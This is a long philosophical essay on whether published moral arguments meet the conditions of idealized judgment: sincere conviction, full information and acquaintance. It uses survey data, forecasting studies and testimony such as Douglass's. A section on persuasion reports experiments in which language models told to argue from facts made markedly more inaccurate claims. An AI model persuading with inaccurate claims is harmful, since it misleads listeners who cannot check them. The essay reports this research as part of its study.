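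This works badly when there are three rivals. If consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics have equal numbers of trustworthy supporters, a conciliationist should give each a probability of about one third, and nobody could even speculate that one of them is true. Goldberg could require only that a philosopher think her view the most likely option. Barnett thinks even this requirement is too strong, and explains why with the example of a five-person logic team.

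A team of five has to choose between two answers by majority vote. One member, Vi, is right 90% of the time, and the other four are each right 75% of the time, independently of one another. Vi votes first. A teammate who worked out the opposite answer should think that Vi is probably right. But the team is right about 93% of the time if everyone votes for the answer they worked out themselves, and only 90% of the time if everyone copies Vi. So the teammate helps the team more by voting for her own answer, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

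Barnett proposes that philosophers choose their views in the same way. They should set aside the evidence of other philosophers' agreement or disagreement and adopt the view that the remaining evidence seems to them to support. He calls the resulting attitude a disagreement-insulated inclination. His example is Pat, who finds the arguments for physicalism (the view that everything is physical) convincing. When most of her colleagues become dualists, she still sees nothing wrong with those arguments. She may now think dualism more likely to be true and would be wise to bet on it, but she can sincerely go on defending physicalism because her own assessment of the arguments still favors it.

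How she should act, though, depends on her role. Barnett imagines Gavin, an expert who thinks a proposed policy would do good, although most other experts expect it to do harm. In past disagreements like this one, Gavin has usually been wrong. If he is the governor, he should veto the policy. If he sits on a committee assessing it, he should argue in its favour, so that the others can find the flaw in his reasoning or discover that he is right. Philosophical articles are much more like Gavin's speech to the committee than his decision as governor. Anyone who concluded from the speech that Gavin expected the policy to do good, all things considered, would be mistaken, even though Gavin had not lied.

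Barnett accepts that setting disagreement aside makes each philosopher less likely to be right, but he thinks the sincerity and variety it preserves can outweigh the loss of accuracy. He does not defend setting aside every kind of self-doubt. For example, he thinks a philosopher who learns that she overvalues elegant theories should usually correct for it, because this would make her more accurate without pushing everyone towards the same opinion.

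### Novelty and defensibility

Philosophers also have professional reasons to defend claims that they do not firmly believe. Journal editors want articles that add something new, and an author has to defend her claim well enough to satisfy expert referees. A surprising thesis with an ingenious defence can meet both demands even if its author thinks it has only a modest chance of being true. In *Against Publishing Without Belief*, Basu argues that the incentives and norms behind fake news also exist in universities, because academics and journalists both work under pressure to publish.

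These incentives can make the literature a misleading guide to what philosophers think, even if every author is sincere. Suppose that 95 of 100 philosophers think people may break a trivial promise to save a life, and five think they may not. Few of the 95 would write an article defending something so obvious, and few editors would accept it. If the other five each publish a clever defence of their view, a reader will find five articles against breaking the promise and none defending the majority view.

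An author's firmest convictions may therefore be among her premises. Singer's readers already agree that he should save the drowning child, so he can use the case to argue for something they do not yet accept. But an author chooses premises partly because her readers will grant them, and she may argue from a premise that they accept and she doubts.

### Judgments and arguments to weigh

Wide reflective equilibrium needs arguments as well as considered judgments, and a text can supply arguments even if its author does not believe them. Suppose a student who opposes flooding the farms reads an essay in favour of it, written by someone who was only practising for a debate. If the essay contains a consideration she had missed, she should take it into account, and learning why the essay was written would not weaken that consideration.

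The argument affects her equilibrium only if it changes what she thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that principles and theories influence the process only through the judgments of the person deliberating. She can safely use the debater's essay because she has to assess its argument before it can persuade her.

Counting an essay as a considered judgment in its own right is a mistake. If a researcher collects ten essays on the flood scheme and finds that seven support it, she may report that seven people judge it permissible. But if three of the seven were written for debates, she has evidence of only four such judgments. The mistake matters most to someone who uses a literature to find out what people think, as in the public versions of reflective equilibrium. A person seeking her own equilibrium starts from her own judgments, and even a sincere article's conclusion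 is not among them until she is convinced of it.

Most authors probably believe what they publish, so an article is still some evidence of a conviction. That evidence is weaker the more often people without the conviction would have written the same article, and the incentives of publishing make them more likely to do so.

### Does a considered judgment need confidence?

The objection so far relies on Rawls's requirement of confidence, which some philosophers reject. Rawls sees the requirement as a way to keep out distorted judgments. T. M. Scanlon defends it more modestly, as a compromise between the ideal of accounting for all of a person's judgments and the practical limits on doing so.

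Joseph Raz replies that a method meant to describe someone's moral capacity defeats its own purpose if it leaves out some of her moral judgments. A lack of confidence makes a judgment more likely to be rejected during reflection, but is no reason to exclude it beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the danger of doing so with a man of far-right commitments who is still somewhat drawn to equality and liberty. If he keeps only his confident judgments, he discards the ones that might have led him to better principles.

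Knight makes a similar point with the example of a man preoccupied with terrorism, and adds that the requirement is unnecessary. When judgments conflict, people are usually more ready to give up the one they hold less firmly, so confidence already influences the process. If someone still retains a hesitant judgment, it is because they found something in it worth keeping.

Raz and Knight seem right that even weak judgments should enter the process. If so, many more published conclusions could count as starting judgments, including those their authors only lean towards. But a debater who has no opinion on the flooding doesn't have even a weak judgment to include.

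| Author's attitude to the conclusion | A starting judgment if confidence is required? | A starting judgment if it is not? | Can the text supply an argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly believes it | Yes, if Rawls's other conditions hold | Yes, if those conditions hold | Yes |
| Leans towards it | No | Yes, if those conditions hold | Yes |
| Finds the arguments for it convincing but thinks a rival more likely, as Pat does | No | Debatable | Yes |
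| Has no opinion and defends it as an exercise | No | No | Yes |

Pat's case is debatable because physicalism still seems right to her. But her all-things-considered judgment favours dualism, and wide reflective equilibrium requires taking everything relevant into account, presumably including her beliefs about disagreement.

Dropping the requirement also creates a difficulty for anyone working from texts. Knight can do without it because a person knows roughly how firmly she holds each of her judgments and can give up the weaker ones first. Readers usually can't tell how firmly an author holds a judgment. An author who is almost certain and one who has serious doubts can both write "I conclude that the city may flood the farms", and a reader who gives the two essays equal weight loses the information about confidence that Knight's defence depends on.

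### How stable philosophers' views are

Surveys are a way to learn what philosophers think without relying on their articles. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) compares surveys from 2009 and 2020 that shared 30 questions. In 2009, 931 philosophers from 99 leading departments took part. Some of them answered again in 2020, and the published percentages are consistent with 337 repeat respondents, a little over a third of the original group.

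The table shows this group's answers on moral questions. The swing compares an answer's share with the average share of the listed answers to the same question, so a general move to "other" does not count as a move away from any particular listed answer.

| Answer | 2009 | 2020 | Swing in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five | 74.8% | 67.4% | −5.9 |
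| Do not divert it | 6.2% | 10.7% | +5.9 |
| Consequentialism (only consequences make acts right or wrong) | 29.4% | 23.7% | −4.0 |
| Deontology (some duties hold whatever the consequences) | 22.8% | 20.8% | −0.4 |
| Virtue ethics (good character is fundamental) | 16.0% | 18.7% | +4.4 |
| Cognitivism (moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false) | 69.1% | 62.9% | −4.2 |
| Moral realism (there are objective moral facts) | 54.9% | 56.4% | +2.2 |

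Across all 30 questions, most swings were under two points, and Bourget and Chalmers think this tends to confirm the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views. Four of the ten largest swings they list were on moral questions, including the largest, on the trolley problem. The 2020 survey added a related case, which may partly explain that swing, because the order in which people see such cases affects their answers.

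Many individuals can change their answers even when the totals change little. In a group of 337, support for consequentialism fell from 99 people to 80. That could mean that 19 people abandoned it and nobody adopted it, or that 50 abandoned it and 31 others adopted it. Across all the answers on normative ethics, at least 26 people must have changed theirs, but the totals give no useful upper limit. Some of those 26 may not have changed their minds, since the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several theories at once, and the comparison counts such answers as "other". The people who answered both times may also be unusual, because they were willing to take a long survey twice.

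These percentages don't measure confidence either, because PhilPapers, the online philosophy index behind the surveys, counts people who lean towards an answer together with those who accept it. A philosopher who went from certainty to a slight leaning would appear not to have moved. The comparison also leaves out what people published. Someone could have chosen virtue ethics in both surveys and spent the eleven years between them defending consequentialism in print.

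## Complete and accurate information

An author who firmly believes her conclusion may still have some facts wrong or know too few of them. Whether she could know enough depends on how much information an account of idealized judgment requires.

### How much a judge has to know

Firth requires his ideal observer to know every non-moral fact. In the flood case, that includes how each farmer's grandchildren will fare and what every official said in private. No writer could know all this or fit it into a text. Firth's standard is still useful because it lets us say that an essayist missed something important even when nobody could have told her.

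Brandt asks only for the relevant information that is available, by which he means roughly what the science of the day accepts and what publicly accessible evidence supports. He calls a choice objectively rational if it takes account of all of this information, and subjectively rational if it takes account of whatever the person's own evidence supports at the time. Suppose the flood essayist has not come across a report in the city library that contradicts the official survey of river levels. Her support for the flooding may be subjectively rational, but it is not objectively rational.

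A writer with a narrow question, a good library and a free year might come close to meeting Brandt's standard. But the research relevant to a broad question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, ranges from animal neurology to farm economics, and no one person could read it all.

Rawls requires a person to be reasonably well informed, which means knowing enough to judge the case. Writers can meet this standard, and often do on familiar questions. But they can't always tell when they have met it, because whether they know enough depends partly on facts they don't know. An author may feel ready to write after reading four reports, when a fifth would have changed her mind.

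Philosophers who study welfare face a similar choice of standards. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends theories based on the preferences people can form with accurate information and careful thought, rather than those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He holds that information comes in degrees and that how much a person needs can vary with the person and the choice. The same seems true of moral judgment, since deciding whether to return a borrowed book takes fewer facts than deciding whether to close a hospital. Fumagalli also warns that some information requirements are poor guides to what is good for a person, so a writer who meets one of them may still not have learned the facts that matter.

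All three standards concern facts. Knowing what it is like to lose a farm is a further requirement. A writer could read every report and still not meet it.

### What an argument leaves out

Suppose a county has two hospitals, North and South, and can afford to keep only one. Each treats 1,000 emergency patients a year. A columnist argues that the county ought to keep whichever hospital would save more lives. He reports that 900 of North's patients survive, compared with 800 of South's, and concludes that the county ought to close South. His figures are correct and his principle is reasonable. He also answers the obvious objection, that people near South will have to travel further, by showing that the extra journey takes only four minutes.

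He does not mention that ambulance crews take most of the severe cases to South.

| Patients | Survivors at North | Survivors at South |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 855 of 900 (95%) | 392 of 400 (98%) |
| Severe cases | 45 of 100 (45%) | 408 of 600 (68%) |
| All cases | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

South has higher survival rates for both mild and severe cases. If each hospital could treat all 2,000 patients at its present survival rates, 1,750 would survive at South and 1,550 at North. By the columnist's own principle, the county ought to close North. Following his advice would result in 200 more deaths a year.

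The columnist's argument is not valid, because the survival figures support his conclusion only if nothing else explains the difference between the hospitals. Most arguments about what people ought to do can be overturned in this way, since a better reason against doing something can outweigh a good reason for it.

The columnist could make his argument valid by adding the premise that no other fact affects which hospital would save more lives. Singer's argument about famine relief already includes a similar premise, that well-off people can give without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. But readers can't confirm such a premise from the text alone, because it concerns everything the author has not mentioned.

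Philosophers have a rule, which Rudolf Carnap called the requirement of total evidence, that people should base their confidence in a claim on all the relevant evidence they have. The columnist broke this rule if he knew where the ambulances went and ignored it. If he had never heard about the ambulances, he may have followed the rule perfectly, but the county would still lose the same 200 patients by taking his advice.

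A reviewer who compares the column with the hospitals' records will find that every number matches. To discover the omission, she has to think of a question the column doesn't raise and look for the answer elsewhere. Someone who has worked in an emergency department might immediately ask how ill the patients were, but most readers would be more likely to check the arithmetic.

Whether the column was a careful argument depends on which facts are used to judge if its premises were sufficient for its conclusion. If only the facts the author could reasonably be expected to know count, a careful argument can omit a decisive fact. Counting all the facts would rule out such omissions, but readers could then no longer tell from the text whether an argument is careful.

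### Written reasons and accurate forecasts

Omissions would be less worrying if people who explain their reasoning well also tended to get the facts right. The best evidence that they do comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people predict political and economic events and write down their reasons. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, used software to analyse these reasons and compared the results with the forecasts' accuracy. A manuscript version, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, gives detailed figures.

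Their first sample came from a 2019 tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The tournament had 399 questions, such as whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between 20 June and 30 September. The forecasters worked through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The researchers excluded very short explanations and forecasts made when the answer was almost certain, which left 27,507 explanations by 485 people. They scored each forecast by the gap between its probabilities and what happened, then compared that score with that of a consensus forecast from the same day, so that nobody gained an advantage by answering easy questions.

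Two features of the explanations were especially good predictors of accuracy:

- Comparison classes are sets of similar past cases. One forecaster noted that the last known North Korean launch of this kind was in 2017. Another, who used no comparison class, speculated that Kim Jong Un seeks attention when he feels ignored.
- Dialectical complexity is the extent to which a writer considers conflicting points of view. The researchers contrast it with elaborative complexity, which comes from adding more reasons for the same side.

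In this sample, accuracy correlated at .18 with the use of comparison classes and .20 with dialectical complexity, but only .11 with elaborative complexity, about the same as with the length of the explanation. This suggests that addressing the opposing case is a better sign of accuracy than adding further support, which gives some support to the view that careful argument includes answering objections.

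The second sample contained 69,263 forecasts on 481 questions from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in earlier IARPA tournaments between 2010 and 2015. The correlations were higher in this sample, at .32 for comparison classes and .28 for dialectical complexity. Tentative words such as "perhaps" had predicted accuracy in the 2019 tournament (.17) but did not here (.03). Links to sources and quotations also did not consistently predict accuracy across the two samples.

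We can convert these correlations into the likelihood ratios that measure how closely a feature tracks a condition. If accuracy and the use of comparison classes are both normally distributed, a correlation of .32 means that a forecaster who uses comparison classes more than the median has about a 60% chance of being more accurate than the median, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. A correlation of .20 gives a chance of about 56% and a ratio of about 1.3. These features are therefore weak evidence of accuracy. They were also averaged over many explanations by each person, about 57 in the 2019 tournament, so a single essay would usually be weaker evidence.

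The correlation in the second sample may be stronger partly because the sample combines different groups. The Good Judgment Project trained some forecasters to use comparison classes and put some into teams, and both improved accuracy. Even so, the explanations contained information that the forecasters' own reports lacked. In the final year, the comparison classes that software found in the text predicted accuracy better (.33) than the box forecasters ticked to say whether they had used one (.15).

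In its final year, the project also held some forecasters accountable for how well their written explanations followed the training guidelines. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that this added about 21 words to each explanation but only 0.04 to standardized accuracy, while working in a team added about 9 words and 0.18 to accuracy. Yet after adjusting for length, both changes increased the use of comparison classes by about the same amount. Comparison classes are therefore a less reliable sign of accuracy when people use them to satisfy a judge, as authors may when they write for reviewers.

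These results all come from checking forecasts against what later happened, but no later event will show whether a county ought to close a hospital. Researchers could check the columnist's prediction that closing South would save lives, and the features that predict accuracy in tournaments may well predict it there too. They could not use the same method to check his principle that the county should keep whichever hospital saves more lives, even if the other serves people who have nowhere else to go. The forecasting results are therefore evidence about the factual premises of moral arguments, but they leave open whether authors who get the facts right also choose better principles.

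Tournaments also reward only accuracy, while most moral essays are meant to persuade. Karvetski and colleagues recommend testing their measures on political debates and media commentary, where people often care more about persuading than being right.

### When persuasion and accuracy separate

Researchers have studied persuasion most closely with language models, because they can tell a model how to argue and then check its claims. The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a view. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with the view from 0 to 100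 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

The researchers gave the models eight sets of instructions. The models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Other instructions, such as to appeal to the listener's moral values, did worse than that simple request.

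The researchers then used an AI system with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset of the claims (correlation .84). Across all the experiments, the system rated 81% of claims as accurate, but the most persuasive models became much less accurate when the researchers told them to use facts.

| Model | Accurate claims under other instructions | Accurate claims when told to use facts |
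|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

A persuader's accuracy and persuasiveness do not always improve together. In one training method, a second model predicted which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and the researchers used that reply. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In another method, the researchers trained the same models on earlier persuasive conversations. This made their claims 4.9 points more accurate but had no clear effect on persuasion.

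The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of trying to persuade with many claims. A human author who fills an essay with statistics may run a similar risk, though the researchers measured accuracy only in conversations. They also tested the persuasiveness of fixed 200-word messages, and found that one by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, about three points less than a conversation with the same model.

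In a later series of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with members of the public, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points, six more than the championship debaters. When the researchers slowed an AI system down and shortened its messages to human length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than coached debaters.

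Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This difference is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter, because there are only 13 averages and persuaders who make more claims usually make a larger number of accurate ones too.

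The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (.05) with listeners' ratings of whether the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were associated as strongly as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the researcher Jillian Fisher calls it an open question why facts make chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive. The 2026 experiments cast doubt on that contrast, because human persuaders who made more claims also tended to do better. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong a case is. If so, readers may mistake an essay full of facts for a well-informed one.

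The models in these experiments were trying to persuade and did not have to answer objections, so the results do not show that careful arguments are inaccurate. Referees should also do better than the listeners, who had only a few minutes and little reason to check claims. But the informal logicians' standard of acceptability depends on what an audience could rationally believe. If the audience cannot recognize false claims, its approval is poor evidence that the premises are true.

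The effects on opinion mostly faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does not show that anyone had corrected the false claims, because people may have drifted back towards their earlier opinions.

### Can critics supply the missing facts?

A defender of published argument can reply that no single author needs to be fully informed, because critics can supply missing facts over time. A nurse at South may read the column and write to the newspaper about the ambulances, and another reader may then ask how many severe cases North could handle.

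Results from the Good Judgment Project support this reply. Its organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone and others to groups in which they explained their forecasts to one another. Those in groups were more accurate and linked to more sources. The improvement may have come partly from greater motivation, but sharing information plausibly contributed too.

A missing fact is also more likely to come out when an argument has more readers. Suppose one reader in 200 knows where the ambulances go, and one in ten of those would write a letter that the newspaper prints. With 1,000 readers, the fact has about a 39% chance of appearing in print, and with 10,000 it has more than a 99% chance. A widely read argument that has survived years of criticism is therefore better evidence of full information than one published this morning.

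However, the letter may appear a month after the county has closed the hospital, and people who read the original column may never see the reply. Criticism also works badly if the people who know the missing facts cannot publish them, as often happened when authors defended slavery. If the newspaper refuses to print letters from South's staff, a larger readership may make little difference.

Critics can't point out a fact that nobody knows. In 1830, hardly any doctor suspected that he could carry a deadly infection on his hands from a corpse to a woman in labour. An author writing then about what doctors owe their patients could have discussed skill, honesty, consent and fees, and answered every critic, without mentioning that doctors should wash their hands. By Firth's standard, he would have missed one of the most important facts about his subject. By Brandt's, he could have had all the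 available information, because the science of the day did not include this fact. By Rawls's, he could have been reasonably well informed. His critics would have shared his ignorance, so their failure to object would have been no evidence that his information was complete.

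## Acquaintance and vivid understanding

Even an author who has all the available facts may lack acquaintance, which means knowing what an experience or way of life is like.

### Facts, experience and imagination

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black and white room and has learned everything science can teach about colour. When she walks out and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Philosophers still dispute whether she learns a new fact or gains an ability, such as imagining red things.

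The answer affects how omniscience and omnipercipience are related in Firth's account. If Mary learns a fact, an omniscient observer would already know it, and omnipercipience would add only the vividness with which the observer pictures it. If she gains an ability, an observer could know every fact and still lack that ability.

Idealized-value theorists also differ over whether a judge needs experience or only imagination. Mill says that if a fool or a pig disagrees with Socrates about the best life, it is because they know only their own side of the question. To be competent in his sense, the flood essayist would need to have lived through floods in both the city and the country. Firth's observer need not have lived through anything, but to be omnipercipient it would have to imagine the water from inside every house the flood might enter. Railton's advisor needs to imagine only one person's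 life this vividly. Sobel points out that David Lewis requires an ideal judge to have completely accurate powers of imagination, but not to know every truth.

Imagination cannot fully replace experience, because it draws its materials from experience. Philosophy Talk's *What Is a “Vivid” Mental Image?* gives the example of someone who has never felt pain. She can know that people dislike it, but she lacks the kind of concept she would need to imagine it.

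### Sobel's dilemma about many lives

On a full-information account, a single judge has to compare all the lives open to a person. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), asks how the judge could find out what each life is like. If some experiences teach things that people can't learn in any other way, reading a report on each life won't teach her those things, because the reports will leave them out, as Mary's textbooks did.

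If the judge instead lives the lives one after another and remembers each, the earlier lives will change how she experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, a judge who has experienced many first kisses can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. A farmer's contentment may likewise depend on never having seriously thought of living anywhere else, and a judge who remembers a hundred other lives cannot be content in that way.

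Erasing her memories before each life would solve this problem, but she would need them back to compare the lives. Her selves would also disagree. As a nun, she thinks nothing matters more than prayer, but as a gambler she thinks prayer is a waste of time. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices, since each self is a candidate for the judge's role. He suggests that if she were asked only at the end, when she remembers everything, she might go mad, or find her original self so limited that she would wish that self dead.

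These cases rest on a more general claim, which Murphy quotes from Sobel's article, that the limits idealizing removes help shape how people value things.

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, largely agrees with Sobel but puts more weight on practical limits. Learning enough about one's options could take many lifetimes. Suppose a farmer will make only 20 more yes-or-no decisions that matter, over 50 years. Those decisions allow 1,048,576 different lives, and living through all of them would take about 52 million years.

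A defender can answer that an ideal judge doesn't have to be practical, and that a powerful enough mind could take in so many lives. This answer brings out a tension Loeb sees in the theories. They rely on the intuition that better information improves a person's desires, as when a thirsty man stops wanting a drink once he learns it is poisoned. They also rely on the intuition that a person's good must connect with what motivates her. Loeb argues that no single theory accommodates both. In the farmer's case, the more we strengthen the judge's mind to take in all those lives, the less reason we have to think her motives are still the farmer's.

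### Does the informed self have authority?

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind full information accounts as a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person could take in every perspective she might have on her possible lives. Rosati doubts that what a person would want from that point of view has authority over her as she actually is.

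In a 1995 review of her article, Kurt Norlin illustrates the doubt with the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how this hurts them, her informed self must be able to empathize with them. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may care no more about what this self wants for her than someone who hates chocolate cares which dessert an imaginary chocolate-lover would order.

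Railton's account is supposed to avoid this by asking what the informed self would want for the actual one. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, objects that Railton gives the advisor no standard for adjusting his own tastes to someone else. An advisor who has learned to love fine wine might not want it for an actual self who would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. But in making that adjustment, he is already using an idea of what benefits people, which is the idea the theory was meant to explain. Requiring him to be benevolent causes the same problem, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone.

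Rosati is not certain that her objection about authority succeeds. According to Shemmer, she allows that the informed self could have authority if its viewpoint addressed the concerns that made the person want better information. Rosati worries that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) by proposing to count those ideals among the motives.

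Rosati also argues that no such advisor could exist. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is deciding which sensibilities to keep. Rosati thinks an advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would need a personality so changeable that the advisor would have no basis left for preferring one to the other. Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't proved this, only that such a person is very hard to imagine. I think Norlin is right, but the difficulty of imagining such an advisor still matters to anyone who hopes to predict what the advisor would say.

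### Replies that ask for less

Norlin also points out that both of Rosati's arguments concern a judge who knows everything about her options. They may not apply to a theory on which the judge knows all she is capable of knowing.

Fumagalli takes this more modest approach, defending only preferences that people can actually form. He accepts that the usual criticisms cast doubt on theories that require complete information.

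One objection Fumagalli answers is close to Rosati's. The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that a self with a radically different brain would be a different individual and so could not judge his welfare. Fumagalli replies that nobody has to imagine such a self, because a researcher can look for the actual person's preferences that are consistent and rest on accurate information. One method he discusses treats an option as better for someone if she never chooses the alternative when both are available. If her choices vary with irrelevant features of the situation, the method does not determine which option is better for her unless some of those choices were clearly mistakes.

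This answers the worry about a superhuman stranger well, but it helps less with acquaintance. A farmer who has never lived in a town may always choose the farm, and have accurate figures on rents and wages, without knowing what town life would be like for her.

In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy proposes to drop the idealization, so that a person's good consists in getting what she actually desires. The obvious difficulty is a desire that rests on a false belief, such as Lonnie's desire for milk when he is dehydrated. Murphy thinks the simple theory can handle such cases. One way would be to say that Lonnie wants milk only as a means to feeling better, and it won't make him feel better. Murphy also denies that a desire should count for less merely because a false belief caused it.

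If Murphy is right, the flood essayist could find out what is good for the farmers by asking what they want, without learning what their lives are like. But the theory has trouble with goods nobody has thought to want. It implies that someone who has never tasted pineapple, and has no wish to, would gain nothing from it unless it satisfied some broader desire, perhaps for pleasant food.

### Vivid in more than one way

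Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, argues that requiring a judge with ordinary powers to picture the relevant facts vividly is still not definite enough, because people can represent the same facts vividly in different ways and respond differently to each. One account of the flood might describe cattle drowning in a locked barn, and another an old man in the city whose neighbours carry him down the stairs through brown water. Both could be accurate, but a reader who begins with the barn may end up with different sympathies from one who begins with the stairs. Brandt could require the judge to picture both scenes, but he would then have to say in what order, for how long and from whose position.

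An author makes these choices whenever she describes anything. *Vivid descriptions and intense imaginings* (2018) discusses a literary description of a winter landscape. Its vividness probably comes in part from movement, such as snow that releases "a flash of diamonds", and from emotional and evaluative words. People out in the snow seldom experience it that way, so the description may be more vivid than an ordinary winter walk and still be a poor guide to what one is like.

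A reader's strong feelings are not a reliable sign of understanding either. *Two Kinds of Imaginative Vividness* notes that fiction usually stirs more emotion than thought experiments do, and that current accounts of vividness do not clearly explain why. A novel about the flood could make a reader cry and still give them the wrong idea of what the farmers minded most.

### Douglass as arguer and witness

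Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, both argued against slavery and described it as a witness. In his 1852 speech on the Fourth of July, he argues that slaveholders already concede that a slave is a human being. He says that Virginia punishes 72 crimes with death when a black man commits them, but only two of those when a white man does. A state would not punish people for their crimes unless it considered them responsible for their actions. A listener can follow this argument without knowing how slaves lived, and someone who had never met a slave could have written it.

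Douglass's *Narrative* (1845), by contrast, describes how he slept as a child on a clay floor in a stolen corn sack, with his feet sticking out. Frost cracked them so badly, he writes, that "the pen with which I am writing might be laid in the gashes". A sentence stating that enslaved children suffered from the cold would give the same fact, but measuring the gashes with a pen lets readers use an object they have held to imagine an injury unfamiliar to them.

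Douglass doubted that argument could do this. He thought hearing the slaves' songs would do more to impress some minds with the horror of slavery than reading "whole volumes of philosophy". But hearing them was not always enough. In the North he was astonished to meet people who took the singing as evidence that slaves were happy, and he adds that he did not understand the songs' deep meaning when he was a slave. By the time he wrote, he had known both slavery and freedom, which makes him an unusually good example of Mill's competent judge. His later distance from slavery seems to have helped him understand it, so Sobel's point that living one life changes how a person sees another doesn't always count against the judge.

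An author can meet the standards for careful argument equally well with or without acquaintance. First-person detail is better evidence of acquaintance, but authors can also supply it without having had the experience. *Fragments* (1995), which Binjamin Wilkomirski presented as a memoir of his childhood in Nazi camps, won prizes and moved many readers before investigators found that he had spent the war in Switzerland. Douglass gave readers more evidence by naming the people and plantations in his story, although this increased the danger of recapture.

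### The child on the beach

Testimony is harder to interpret when people disagree about whether a way of life is bad at all. Peter Singer has argued that parents should be allowed to end the lives of some severely disabled newborns, partly because he expects such children to have worse prospects. Harriet McBryde Johnson, a lawyer who had a muscle-wasting disease from birth, debated him at Princeton and described the encounter in *Unspeakable Conversations* (2003).

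When Johnson denied that disabled people are worse off, Singer asked her to consider a disabled child on a beach, watching other children play. She remembered playing on the beach as a disabled child and being annoyed that people felt sorry for her. She also describes the sensual pleasure of speeding through Charleston's warm streets in her power chair.

Singer's example was vivid, but he imagined the beach as an onlooker, and Johnson's memory corrects that picture. It doesn't settle how the two lives compare, because she had never lived without her disability and Singer had never lived with it, so neither was a competent judge in Mill's sense. People who become disabled as adults have known both lives. A critic may say that they have merely adapted by lowering their expectations to fit what they can do. That sometimes happens, but people without disabilities have adapted to their lives too,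 and the critic needs a reason to trust one group's satisfaction more than the other's.

### Could any text be enough?

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book on transformative experience, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that all your friends have become vampires and love it. They urge you to join them, but say that a mere human can't understand what it is like. Paul grants that their testimony gives you some information, but argues that it "only goes so far", partly because their preferences are now those of vampires.

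Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can be transformative. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have learned otherwise, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about or who they are. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit from Southeast Asia, is usually only epistemically transformative. Paul repeats one description, that it is like eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer, and remarks that you still won't know from this how it tastes. Having a first child can be transformative in both ways, as can gaining hearing through a cochlear implant after lifelong deafness.

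If Paul is right, no text, however well written, could give a reader full acquaintance with an experience of this kind. But many experiences are less foreign. A reader who has grieved for a parent and come home to a burgled house already has some of what she needs to imagine losing a farm. A good memoir can help her combine what she knows from each, though a reader who has had neither experience will get less from it.

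Paul mainly considers people choosing their own futures, who naturally want to know what those futures will be like for them. She says they could decide instead on impersonal facts about how people generally respond to such experiences, but she finds this unsatisfying for such a personal choice. Relying on these facts is less unsatisfying when the decision concerns other people. A councillor who has never lost a home can learn from many farmers that losing theirs was among the worst things that ever happened to them, and give their loss great weight. The councillor is not omnipercipient, but her judgment may still agree with that of an observer who is. For this she needs testimony from people who know what the loss is like, and reason to trust it.

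### Who writes about whom

Much of what people read about a hardship comes from authors who never suffered it. If farmers wrote one in 20 of the texts on flood schemes, a student who picked ten at random would have about a 60% chance of reading nothing by a farmer. Farmers may be too busy to write, and editors may prefer professional essayists. Laws have also kept people from writing, as when many Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to write. Outsiders may also be partial because of their positions, but even perfectly fair outsiders would lack acquaintance with the hardship.

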